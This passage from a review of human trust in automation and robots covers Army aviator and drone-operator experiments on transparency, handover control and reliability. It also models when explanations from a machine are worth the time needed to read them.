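However, a soldier or firefighter who takes control and checks everything loses much of the benefit of having a robot, and may have no attention to spare. Webb and Hunt want teams to agree before a mission on when control should pass from machine to person, but they accept that there may be little time for this when people must work with an unfamiliar robot in an emergency.

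The approach also requires measuring how much people trust the machine during a mission. Webb and Hunt rule out questionnaires that interrupt dangerous work and suggest observing behaviour instead. In the Bristol experiment with real robots, changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. But a correlation among about 20 people is far from enough to tell when one person's trust has become too low or too high for the next room.

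## Army aviators and drone operators: results from professionals

Most participants in the earlier experiments were students or online workers. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory at Fort Rucker, Alabama, studies professional aviators and drone operators. The aviators it tested behaved as if they trusted automation more when they could decide when to use it, but an extra display explaining the automation did not significantly raise their trust. In two other studies, a 20-point difference in reliability had no clear effect on drone operators' trust or on how much aviators used automation.

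### Four tasks at once

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025), Vogl, Atchley and colleagues studied 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. Each completed four ten-minute sessions of a desktop simulation that involved four simultaneous tasks: putting out warning lights within five seconds, retuning radios when they heard their call sign, holding a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and pumping fuel between tanks.

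Software could take over any of these tasks. It estimated the aviator's workload from the combination of tasks under way and compared the estimate with an upper and a lower limit. With *voluntary* handover, a switch changed colour to suggest automating a task or taking one back, and the aviator decided. With *forced* handover, the software made the change and the aviator could not overrule it.

The *transparent* display had a panel showing the estimated workload and the two limits, while the *opaque* display had only the switches. The panel showed why a handover was due, but not whether the software was doing a task correctly. Aviators could also use the panel to adjust some of the software's decisions, so the study cannot separate the effect of the information from the effect of the extra control.

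Each aviator used all four combinations of display and handover. The researchers measured three things:

- **Workload:** questionnaires, a rating every 30 seconds, heart and pupil recordings, and scores on the tasks.
- **Situation awareness:** mainly questions that appeared when the simulation froze, such as which tasks the software had recently handled (comprehension) or how soon the next workload prompt would come (projection).
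- **Trust:** a questionnaire, the share of time aviators left tasks to the software, and how much they looked at a task while the software was doing it. The researchers counted less looking as more trust.

### How reliable the automation was

Vogl and colleagues set the automation to score a constant 80% on three of the tasks and 85% on tracking. These performance scores are not quite the same as the share of correct decisions. The researchers chose scores similar to or slightly better than a novice's, so that automating everything would not always be the best choice.

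Aviators could notice the software's failures, because a wrong radio setting produced a burst of static and the circle in the tracking task visibly wandered. They also practised with each version beforehand, so they probably knew the software was imperfect before the first session. The study does not report how many errors each aviator noticed.

The automation in this study was about as reliable as the cadets' robots, and the researchers never compared it with a more reliable version, so the results cannot show whether explanations add anything when a machine seldom errs. The panel also could not have worked like the cadets' confidence percentages, because it did not warn that a particular radio setting was wrong.

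### Did the transparent display raise workload?

Vogl and colleagues combined the measures of workload, awareness and trust into one overall comparison for each. The η² values show how much of the relevant variation the display or the type of handover accounted for.

| | Transparent or opaque display | Voluntary or forced handover |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | p = .002, η² = .35 | p = .205, η² = .07 |
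| Situation awareness | p = .005, η² = .29 | p < .001, η² = .58 |
| Trust | p = .098, η² = .11 | p = .002, η² = .34 |

They conclude that the transparent display increased workload and reduced awareness, the opposite of what they had predicted. This is plausible, since an extra panel is one more thing to look at during a busy task. But several of the published averages conflict with their conclusion. The researchers reversed the sign of some scores so that higher numbers would always mean more workload or more trust. The table below restores the original signs.

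| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload questionnaire (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Workload rating during the task (1 to 10) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
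| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Trust in the software's performance (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.14 | 4.03 | 4.24 |
| Looking at the fuel task while automated | 18.0% | 12.4% | 33.3% | 13.6% |

The aviators did not report more workload with the transparent display, either during the task or afterwards. The only individual workload measures that differed significantly between displays were multitasking efficiency (ηp² = .92) and the warning-light score (ηp² = .46). The researchers say both were worse with the transparent display, but their table shows both were better with it.

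The signs in the table are probably right, because the radio scores are lower with forced handover, which matches the researchers' statement that forced handovers disrupted communication. Their conclusion about multitasking and the warning lights would require reading the signs the opposite way.

The combined workload score does not show by itself which display was harder. The researchers built it with principal components analysis, which merges measures that vary together. The sign of each component is arbitrary, so the direction of a difference has to be checked against the original measures. A statistical model identified which display an aviator had used from the workload data with 97% accuracy. The displays clearly had different effects, but the model's accuracy does not show which one raised workload, so the study is weak evidence that transparency does.

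The results for awareness are mixed too. Comprehension was lower with the transparent display, averaging 0.70 against 0.78 with the opaque one (ηp² = .35), and most of the drop occurred with forced handover. But projection was more than twice as high with the transparent display, at 0.63 against 0.29 (ηp² = .62). Vogl and colleagues say projection was better with the opaque display, which again contradicts their averages.

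Another study of professionals found no such drawback. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), had 34 ships' navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Greater transparency improved their situation awareness without raising their mental workload. The navigators' main job was to understand the system, whereas the aviators had up to four other tasks, so an extra panel might still be a burden in a busy cockpit.

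### Why trust did not rise with transparency

The aviators rated the software's performance at about 4 out of 7 on average, so explanations had more room to raise ratings than they did with the perfect scouting robot, where trust was already very high. The transparent display raised the average rating by about 0.13 points. The rough 95% confidence interval implied by the published statistics is −0.1 to 0.35 points, so a large benefit is unlikely.

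The panel's content may explain this. Telling an aviator that the software is taking over the radio because workload has reached its limit doesn't help the aviator judge whether it will choose the right frequency. The result is therefore evidence about explaining handovers, not about whether sensor reports or confidence statements would have raised trust.

### Control over the handover

Voluntary handover increased the combined trust score, but the evidence comes mainly from where aviators looked. While the fuel task was automated, they spent an average of 13% of their looking time on it when handover was voluntary, compared with 26% when it was forced (p = .049, ηp² = .28). No other single measure of trust differed significantly. Aviators rated the software's performance 0.24 points higher with voluntary handover, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

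Aviators may have looked at the automation less because they trusted it more, as the researchers assume, but there are other possible explanations. When handover was voluntary, aviators could choose to automate the tasks they felt safest leaving alone. Forced handover meant the software could return a task at any moment, so even an aviator who trusted it completely would have reason to watch it and be ready.

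Voluntary handover had clearer benefits for the work itself. Radio scores averaged 69 with voluntary handover and 44 with forced handover (ηp² = .65), and comprehension averaged 0.84 and 0.64 (ηp² = .63). Some of the gain in comprehension may have come from the questions, because people more easily remember which tasks the software handled if they switched it on themselves. With voluntary handover, however, aviators were slightly worse at reporting the immediate state of the simulation, such as which lights were on (0.56 against 0.64, p = .020).

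In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 Army aviators used the same simulation and could switch on automation themselves or in response to a prompt. How long they used the automation was more strongly linked to starting it themselves (β = 0.309) than to accepting a prompt (β = 0.193).

That comparison does not show that control made aviators rely on the software for longer. The researchers did not assign people to start the automation themselves, and those who did so may have wanted it more. Prompts also appeared only after performance had dropped, when less of the five-minute trial remained. A rough calculation from the standard errors suggests the difference between the two links could be due to chance.

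### Showing less by default

Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays and voluntary handover as the default for Army aviation, with more information available on demand or during training. They would reserve forced handover for emergencies, such as an imminent collision, and have the system justify it clearly.

The case for voluntary handover is fairly good, although the study did not include an emergency or an aviator who was unable to respond. The case for the opaque display is much weaker, because the average scores do not support the researchers' view that it works better with voluntary handover. Under voluntary handover, the transparent display scored higher on average for multitasking, radio use and projection, and only slightly lower for comprehension (0.82 against 0.85).

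The study did not test information on demand either. In Western Australia, operators who could choose their display were no more accurate than those with a fixed one. Showing information only on request is also a practical problem when that information is a warning, because a soldier who hears a confident but wrong all-clear has no particular reason to ask for the sensor readings that would contradict it.

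Hiding the workload panel would carry less of this risk because the panel does not warn of errors. A designer could reasonably hide it during difficult flying while still showing any sensor conflict or unusually low confidence figure. The study does not justify hiding every kind of explanation.

### Drone operators and false alarms

The laboratory had earlier tried to produce high and low trust in a more realistic setting. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of 22 soldiers who operated Gray Eagle or Shadow drones. Each soldier spent an hour controlling a drone's camera in the Army's simulator. Their main task was to look for an important target among civilians, and their second was to test software that reported enemy armoured vehicles.

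The software was 90% accurate for 11 operators and 70% accurate for the other 11. All its errors were false alarms. The operators had to check each report with the camera and confirm or reject it. The researchers expected accuracy to have a large effect on trust (d = 1.0), as it had in similar experiments.

Scores on two trust questionnaires barely differed between the groups (p = .77 and p = .82), with an effect size below 0.2. (The paper gives a t statistic of 3.0 for the first questionnaire, but only 0.30 fits the p-value.) The study was too small to rule out a substantial effect because COVID-19 restrictions prevented the researchers from recruiting the planned 34 people. With 11 operators per group, it had about a 40% chance of missing an effect of the expected size.

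Operators with the more accurate software agreed more strongly with two individual questionnaire items, that it analysed problems consistently (by 0.91 points) and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain (by 1.36 points). This is only weak evidence of an effect, because these were one-tailed tests of single items and the full questionnaires showed no difference.

The operators may also have had little reason to care about the software's accuracy. A false alarm only meant that they had to look through the camera, whereas a mistake by the scouting robot could injure its partner. They had to check every report anyway, so they never had to rely on the software being right.

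An hour may also have been too short to learn the difference. If the software made ten reports, an observer using the earlier formula for the squad robot would estimate the reliability of the better version at 83% and the worse one at 67%, each with an uncertainty of 10 to 13 points.

### Fatigue

The operators took part in the evening, after more than 12 hours on duty. When Wilson and colleagues divided them by how tired they felt after the mission, accuracy seemed to affect trust much more among the most tired (F = 3.8, p < .05).

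| Fatigue | Difference in trust between 90% and 70% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.41 |
| Medium | 1.38 |
| High | 5.02 |

The researchers suggest that tired people want to save effort and see monitoring the software as extra work, so they are less willing to tolerate a system that often fails. They cite two earlier studies in which tired operators became more sensitive to a machine's failures. Other research, however, has found that fatigue makes people depend on machines more.

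The pattern could easily be due to chance, because splitting 22 people by software accuracy and three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four per group on average. Wilson and colleagues also report that operators trusted the more accurate software 2.27 points more across fatigue levels (p < .01), which seems to contradict the questionnaires. That figure is the simple average of the three differences in the table, and most of it comes from the very large difference among the most tired operators.

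The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the researchers did not control how tired people were and operators rated their fatigue only after the mission. Dealing with false alarms may have made some operators more tired, and people who disliked the software may have found the hour more exhausting. A better test would randomly assign operators to work either rested or after a long shift.

### Does reliability always dominate?

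Wilson and colleagues say their experiment supports the view that accuracy is a key factor in trust. Their main comparison does not support this view, although the wider literature does. They cite a 2011 meta-analysis which found that trust depended more on a robot's performance than on the characteristics of its users or surroundings. A 2016 meta-analysis also found that a machine's capability and behaviour strongly affected trust, but people's feelings about automation, such as their confidence in it, had effects of similar size.

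Ranes and colleagues also found no detectable difference in how often aviators used automation when it was 70% or 90% reliable (p > .10). Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust automation nor their trust ratings after each trial predicted how much they used it (p > .48).

The kind of task mattered more. Over 68 trials, aviators switched on automation themselves for the fuel task in 59 and for tracking in 51, but for the radio in only 25 and the warning lights in 24. They were more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. Every ten percentage points of extra automation use improved their scores by about one point, so even the less reliable version may have been worth switching on.

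Busy aviators may also not have noticed the difference in reliability. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024), in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, explain that an earlier version of the software always put out the right warning light but waited longer when its reliability setting was lower. With a five-second limit, the delay would be 0.5 seconds at 90% and 1.5 seconds at 70%. Ranes and colleagues likewise set reliability by adjusting response times.

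Reliability affected trust in the Western Australian vehicle task, where operators knew roughly how reliable their aid was and saw its errors. The Army results therefore do not show that professionals ignore reliability. A fair comparison with students would need both groups to do the same task.

These results are evidence against treating reliability as the deciding factor in every setting. A machine's error rate can affect trust only as far as operators notice the errors, hear about them or suffer the consequences. When the errors do little harm or are hard to see, the machine's workload savings and the operator's control over it may influence use more than its error rate does, even if a rarer and more dangerous failure would change the operator's mind at once.

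## How the value of an explanation changes with reliability

An explanation is most useful when it helps an operator notice an error in time, and how often it can do so depends on how often the machine errs. The table lists, in order of the machine's reliability, the main experiments that compared an explanation with no explanation or a less detailed one. "Errors caught" is the share of wrong advice that people rejected. Changes in trust are on each experiment's own scale.

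| Experiment | Reliability | Compared with | Participants | Effect on trust | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues: vehicle aid | 65% | Less detailed display | 96, mainly students | None detected | Hits up from about 83% to 93%, errors caught from about 67% to 76% |
| U.S. Army Research Laboratory: squad robot | 67% and 100% | Less detailed reasoning | People watching a simulation | No general effect | Not measured |
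| Hussein and colleagues: drone swarm | 70% and 90% | No extra information | 32 people | Rose | More accurate |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*: vehicle aid | 75% | Less detailed display | 131 students | Rose | More right advice accepted, no change in errors caught |
| *Transparent systems, opaque results*: ship navigation | 75% | No confidence figure | 56 students | No benefit | None detected |
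| Wang and colleagues: cadets' scout | 80% | Verdict only | 73 cadets | Up 2.1 points out of 7 | Correct decisions up from 69% to 85% |
| Vogl and colleagues: flight tasks | 80–85% | No workload panel | 24 Army aviators | None detected | Mixed |
| Wang and colleagues: faulty scout, three sensors or confidence | 83% | Verdict only | 74 online workers | Up about 1.8 points out of 7 | Errors caught up from about 43% to 67–72% |
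| Wang and colleagues: faulty scout, two sensors | 83% | Verdict only | 61 online workers | None detected | None detected |
| Gegoff and colleagues: vehicle aid | 90% | Less detailed display | 97, mainly students | None detected | Hits up from about 93% to 95%, errors caught about 67% and 65% |
| Wang and colleagues: perfect scout | 100% | Verdict only | 97 online workers | None detected | None detected |

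Reliability alone does not predict whether an explanation helps. The largest improvements came at 80% and 83% reliability, but three other comparisons between 75% and 85% found little or no benefit. The messages that worked best changed clearly when the machine was wrong. By contrast, the two-sensor message was the same whether a building was empty or held a gunman, and the aviators' panel did not report errors.

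The ship experiment did provide a warning, but a weak one. Students steered a simulated ship away from collisions with help from an aid that recommended turning left or right. The aid was right on 59% of the hardest problems and 100% of the easiest, yet its stated confidence ranged only from 65% to 80%. The stated confidence of the cadets' robot, by contrast, dropped from 96% or 97% to 63% when one of its all-clears was wrong. Even a student who noticed the ship aid's lowest confidence figures had no reason to reject all the advice that came with them, because most of it was right.

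Gegoff and colleagues give the squad robot's two reliability levels as 67% and 100%, so at the lower level its "occasional" errors affected about a third of its decisions. This is the widest gap in reliability in the table, which helps explain why reliability affected trust so much more than the change from fairly full to fuller reasoning did.

None of these experiments tested a machine that was between 90% and 100% reliable, the range an army would presumably want for most of its equipment. Estimating the value of an explanation in that range requires a model.

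### What an explanation is worth per decision

An explanation can help in two ways, by getting people to catch more errors or by getting them to override less good advice. It also takes time to read. For a machine with reliability *r*, the average gain per decision is

**gain = (1 − r) × E × M + r × O × W − t**

- *E* is the rise in the share of errors that people catch.
- *M* is how much more it costs to miss an error than to catch it.
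- *O* is the fall in the share of right advice that people override.
- *W* is the cost of overriding right advice.
- *t* is the cost of reading the explanation.

Trust does not appear in the formula because a higher rating is worth nothing to the team until it changes what someone does.

In the scouting study, confidence statements raised the share of errors caught with the 83% reliable robot from about 43% to 72%, so *E* is 0.29. They cut needless overrides from about 22% to 4%, so *O* is 0.18. Suppose that missing an error takes ten minutes more than catching it, that a needless override wastes one minute on protective gear, and that reading takes five seconds. Five seconds is plausible because more detailed displays in a later vehicle experiment added 1.5 to 5.7 seconds to each correct decision.

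*O* must fall below 0.18 as reliability rises, because people who got no explanation overrode the perfect robot only 6.6% of the time. The table is based on the assumptions that overrides without an explanation fall linearly from 22% at 83% reliability to 6.6% at 100%, that an explanation always cuts them to 4%, and that *E* stays at 0.29 for any machine that errs. Gains are in seconds per decision.

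| Reliability | Gain from errors caught | Gain from fewer overrides | Net gain if a missed error costs 10 minutes | Net gain if it costs 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 29 | 9 | +33 | +352 |
| 90% | 17 | 6 | +19 | +210 |
| 99% | 2 | 2 | −1 | +18 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 | −3 | −3 |

At 99% reliability, the explanation takes slightly more time than it saves if a missed error wastes ten minutes, and it breaks even if the error wastes about 17. A casualty is far worse than a 17-minute delay, so explanations can still be worthwhile for a machine that errs once in a hundred decisions if its errors could cause one. They are harder to justify if the errors only lead to a short wasted trip.

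At 100% reliability, there are no errors to catch, so an explanation can help only by reducing disuse. In this example, even an explanation that eliminated every needless override would save only about four seconds per decision, and it would take five seconds to read. An explanation would be worth reading if needless overrides wasted more time. If each one wasted ten minutes, for example, cutting overrides from 6.6% to 4% would save almost 16 seconds per decision.

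The rates for very reliable machines are optimistic. Operators overrode the perfect scout more often when it gave confidence statements (12.2% against 6.6%), although the difference could be chance. If the statements had the same effect at 99% reliability, the break-even time lost to a missed error would rise from 17 minutes to about 48.

*E* may also shrink as reliability rises. In the vehicle experiment, the fuller display seemed to raise the share of errors caught by nine percentage points at 65% reliability and not at all at 90%. If the gain were only five points at 99%, a missed error would have to waste about 97 minutes to justify the time spent reading the explanation. If there were no gain, catching errors could not justify the reading time, however much time a missed error wasted.

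The cadets' game is a useful second case because its designers fixed the time penalties. An injury lost three minutes and the gear took 40 seconds, so catching an error saved 140 seconds. With the estimated rates for confidence statements, the time saved before subtracting reading time is 0.2 × 0.66 × 140 + 0.8 × 0.04 × 40, or about 20 seconds per building. Over 15 buildings, this adds up to about five minutes, half the time allowed for the mission. Nearly all of the gain comes from caught errors, whereas in the vehicle experiments it came mostly from accepting good advice.

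Disuse may matter more as machines improve. *Transparent systems, opaque results* notes that people rely more on diagnostic aids as reliability rises, but fall further short of the ideal level of reliance. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, people did a detection task alone or with an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. They tended to give the aid too little weight, which hardly mattered at 60%, when the aid was little help, but wasted much of the benefit of the better aids. An explanation that persuaded people to use a highly reliable aid more could help even if it never exposed an error. Explanations had little room to help in this way with the perfect scout, because people already followed more than nine in ten of its recommendations.

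### Why some explanations had no detectable effect

Several explanations have been offered for the null results, or suggest themselves from the data, and they do not all fit the same experiments.

A lack of room on the trust scale could partly explain the results for the perfect scout, which people already trusted at 6.39 out of 7 without an explanation. It doesn't account for the results with the 90% reliable vehicle aid, where trust averaged 3.14 out of 5, or the aviators' software, which scored about 4 out of 7. Even for the scout, it can't be the only reason. People rated their understanding of the scout's decisions at 5.82, more than a point below the maximum, and no message changed that rating significantly.

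**There was nothing to diagnose.** This is partly true by definition for decisions about the perfect scout, which made no errors to catch. The best evidence that diagnosis matters comes from the faulty scout. The two-sensor message barely changed trust or decisions, even though the robot was wrong one time in six. If errors alone made explanations valuable, that message should have helped. Wang and colleagues concluded that an explanation has to help people decide what to do.

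However, some explanations raise trust without any clear diagnostic use. In *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, varying how well a robot explained itself affected both people's trust in its performance and their moral trust in it, meaning trust in qualities such as honesty. The effect did not depend significantly on how predictable the robot was or how easily people could read its intentions. The study measured trust with ratings, which do not show that people would have caught more of the robot's errors.

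The vehicle experiment offers some support for the idea that people stopped reading. They took an average of 14.3 seconds to reach a correct decision with the 90% reliable aid and 17.2 seconds with the 65% reliable one, and they were fastest when the aid was reliable and the display was full. Faster decisions could mean that people read less, but they could also mean that people had fewer mistakes to puzzle over.

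When people could choose their display, they asked for the detailed one on only about four missions in ten, which also suggests limited interest in reading it. But if inattention were the main problem, asking people to read carefully should help, and in *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, reminders to slow down and check the display did not make decisions more accurate. This is evidence against inattention as the main problem but does not rule it out, because the reminders may not have changed how people read.

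Gegoff and colleagues suggest tracking people's eyes or covering parts of the display so that people have to uncover what they want to read. Another test would be to have a machine perform perfectly for a long time and then make one error that its explanation clearly exposes. This would distinguish people who had stopped reading the explanations from those who had kept reading and found nothing wrong, because only the second group would catch the error. None of the experiments in the table did this.

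The samples may well have been too small for the perfect scout, with only 18 to 31 people per group, and for the 90% reliable vehicle aid, because each person saw so few of its errors.

This account is less convincing for the vehicle experiments as a whole. When Tatasciore and colleagues combined six of them, the fuller display clearly helped people accept right advice but did not change how often they rejected wrong advice. Most of those aids were less than 90% reliable, so the combined result does not establish what happens when errors are very rare.

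The ship experiment used the *Bayes factor*, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, and so can support a null result. For overall compliance, the factor was 0.32, meaning that the data were about three times as likely if the confidence figures had no effect, which is modest evidence. For compliance when the aid was wrong, it was 0.45, or about two to one in favor of no effect, which is too weak to support much of a conclusion. People followed wrong advice 61% of the time with the figures and 51% without them, so the figures showed no sign of helping and may have done harm.

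Small groups and trust ratings that had little room to rise are enough to explain why explanations had no detectable effect on trust in the perfect scout. Because that scout made no errors, explanations also had limited scope to change decisions. With the 90% reliable aid, it is more likely that people checked less or that the experiment included too few errors to detect an improvement, but the data are not enough to tell which.

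### Why rare errors are hard to study

If a machine's errors occur at random, the chance of meeting at least one in *n* decisions is

**1 − rⁿ**

In the scouting game, each participant made about 24 decisions. At 99% reliability, the chance of seeing at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%. Nearly four in five participants would therefore have the same experience as someone with a perfect robot.

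The last column of the table gives the estimated number of people a study would need in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 43% to 72% in the share of errors caught. Detecting this rise takes about 45 errors per group. The estimate treats each error as independent, so a real study would probably need more people.

| Reliability | Chance of meeting an error in 24 decisions | Decisions for a 95% chance of meeting one | People per group, 24 decisions each |
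|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 99% | 17 | 12 |
| 90% | 92% | 29 | 19 |
| 99% | 21% | 299 | 188 |
| 99.9% | 2% | 2,995 | 1,875 |

Longer sessions are a difficult solution because the 120 missions in the vehicle experiment already took two and a half hours, including training, and people would tire long before they reached 300. Researchers can instead script an error so that everyone encounters one. But if they add several to a short session, the machine is no longer 99% reliable, and participants may start to check it more carefully. A single error near the end avoids this but yields only one useful decision per person.

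Operators, like researchers, have difficulty judging reliability from a short run of decisions. A robot that is right only 88% of the time would make 24 decisions without an error about one time in 20. An operator who has just seen 24 correct recommendations therefore cannot be sure that the robot is even 90% reliable, and still has reason to read its explanations after an hour without errors.

### Reviews, meta-analyses and a simulation

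Broad reviews are more favorable to transparency than the studies that found no effect. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarizes two reviews, by van de Merwe and colleagues and by Bhaskara and colleagues, as finding that transparency generally helps people work with machines. Sargent and colleagues' meta-analysis, which covered both normal operation and failures, found a large gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed. But its averages combine many kinds of automation, so they do not show whether transparency still helps when failures become rare.

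Only a few experiments have varied reliability and transparency together. Gegoff and colleagues knew of two earlier ones, on the squad robot and the drone swarm, though an experiment with the scouting game had also varied both. They report that transparency improved trust and the use of advice in the swarm experiment, and that these effects did not differ significantly with reliability. The experiment therefore does not clearly support its researchers' recommendation to use transparency especially when a swarm is highly reliable, though with 32 people it could have missed a moderate difference.

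Reliability ranks first in research on what influences trust. A 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues found an average correlation of .60 between trust and a robot's performance, compared with .45 for its other attributes. The correlations for human and environmental factors ranged from .17 to .27. The .45 figure combines transparency with features such as how human-like the robot seems, so it does not measure the effect of explanations alone.

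Something that greatly affects trust may have only a small effect on behaviour. In another meta-analysis, Patton and Wickens found that changing a machine's reliability affected people's trust in it more than twice as strongly as their dependence on it. Across the studies they analysed, people who trusted a machine more than others did were not significantly more likely to depend on it. Whether an explanation raises trust is therefore weak evidence of whether it changes or improves decisions.

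In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) simulated people and robots working on tasks together to study how reliability, transparency, communication and collaboration combine to affect trust. The simulated people's trust changed according to the outcomes they observed and the messages they received. The simulation ran 2,430 times with different combinations of the four factors.

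Reliability accounted for 17.1% of the variation in trust and transparency for 8.0%, but their interaction accounted for only 0.3%. Transparency therefore raised trust by nearly the same amount whether the robots were 40%, 70% or 90% reliable. Kalluri concludes that designers can improve each feature without worrying much about how it combines with the others.

Results from the scouting game contradict that advice. The published statistics imply that the interaction between reliability and explanations accounted for about 22% of the variation in trust that other effects did not explain. The equivalent figure for the simulation is about 0.5%.

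The near absence of an interaction between reliability and explanations results from how the simulation's rules combine, and under those rules the simulated people did not use explanations to catch wrong recommendations. This result is not evidence about how real operators behave. The runs that tested for an interaction also stopped at 90% reliability.

Teams with the least reliable robots ended with the highest trust, 73 out of 100, largely because they started at 70. Kalluri describes this result as dangerous overtrust. Teams with 90% reliable robots started at 20 and ended at 38, while the remaining teams all started at 50 and ended between 59 and 63.

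The model reproduces the order of the influences in the 2021 meta-analysis fairly well, and four of its eight correlations fall within the published ranges. But this is a limited test, because Kalluri used the same meta-analysis to set some of the model's values.

### Briefing operators in advance

An operator who learns before a mission when a machine is likely to fail does not have to read an explanation for every decision. At five seconds each, explanations for 1,000 recommendations take 83 minutes to read, and a 99% reliable machine would get about ten of those recommendations wrong. A ten-minute briefing takes 0.6 seconds per recommendation when spread over the same 1,000.

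In the first ship experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, 72 students were told beforehand that the aid weighed safety, efficiency and the navigation rules, which favour turning right. They followed 72% of its correct advice to turn and 68% of its wrong advice. In an earlier study whose aid ignored the rules, the figures were 66% and 85%.

The comparison is weak because the aid had changed and the two studies used different students. The paper also gives two figures, 63% and 48%, for compliance with advice to turn left in the earlier study. The figure in the new experiment was 61%, so compliance after the briefing either rose by 13 percentage points or barely changed, depending on which earlier figure is comparable. Students followed 72% of the right advice and 68% of the wrong advice, so they barely distinguished between the two.

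That briefing described how the aid reached its advice but not when the aid would fail. A more useful briefing for the scouting game might be: "The camera misses gunmen, so trust the microphone if they disagree." The operator could apply this rule only if the robot also reported what each sensor had found.

A briefing can be enough on its own when the operator can see the conditions that cause errors. An operator who knows that a drone's camera fails in fog can tell when to distrust it by looking outside. Briefings help less with faults that nobody has anticipated, and a warning that a machine "may sometimes be wrong" gives the operator no reason to reject any particular recommendation.

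Machines could also explain only their doubtful decisions. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships and proposed adjusting what the system explains, and when, to the operator's state, to avoid overloading people who may have to take control quickly.

The formula suggests that a similar approach, based on the machine's uncertainty, could suit very reliable machines. Suppose a 99% reliable robot explains only its least certain 5% of decisions, and these include all its errors. Average reading time per decision falls from five seconds to a quarter of a second. If the explanations still raise the share of errors people catch by 29 percentage points, they are worthwhile once a missed error is as bad as losing about a minute and a half, even if people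 make just as many needless overrides.

Four in five of those doubtful recommendations would still be right, so the operator would need some way to check them. The operator would also take a missing explanation as a sign that the robot was confident, which would encourage them to accept the error if the robot were confidently wrong.
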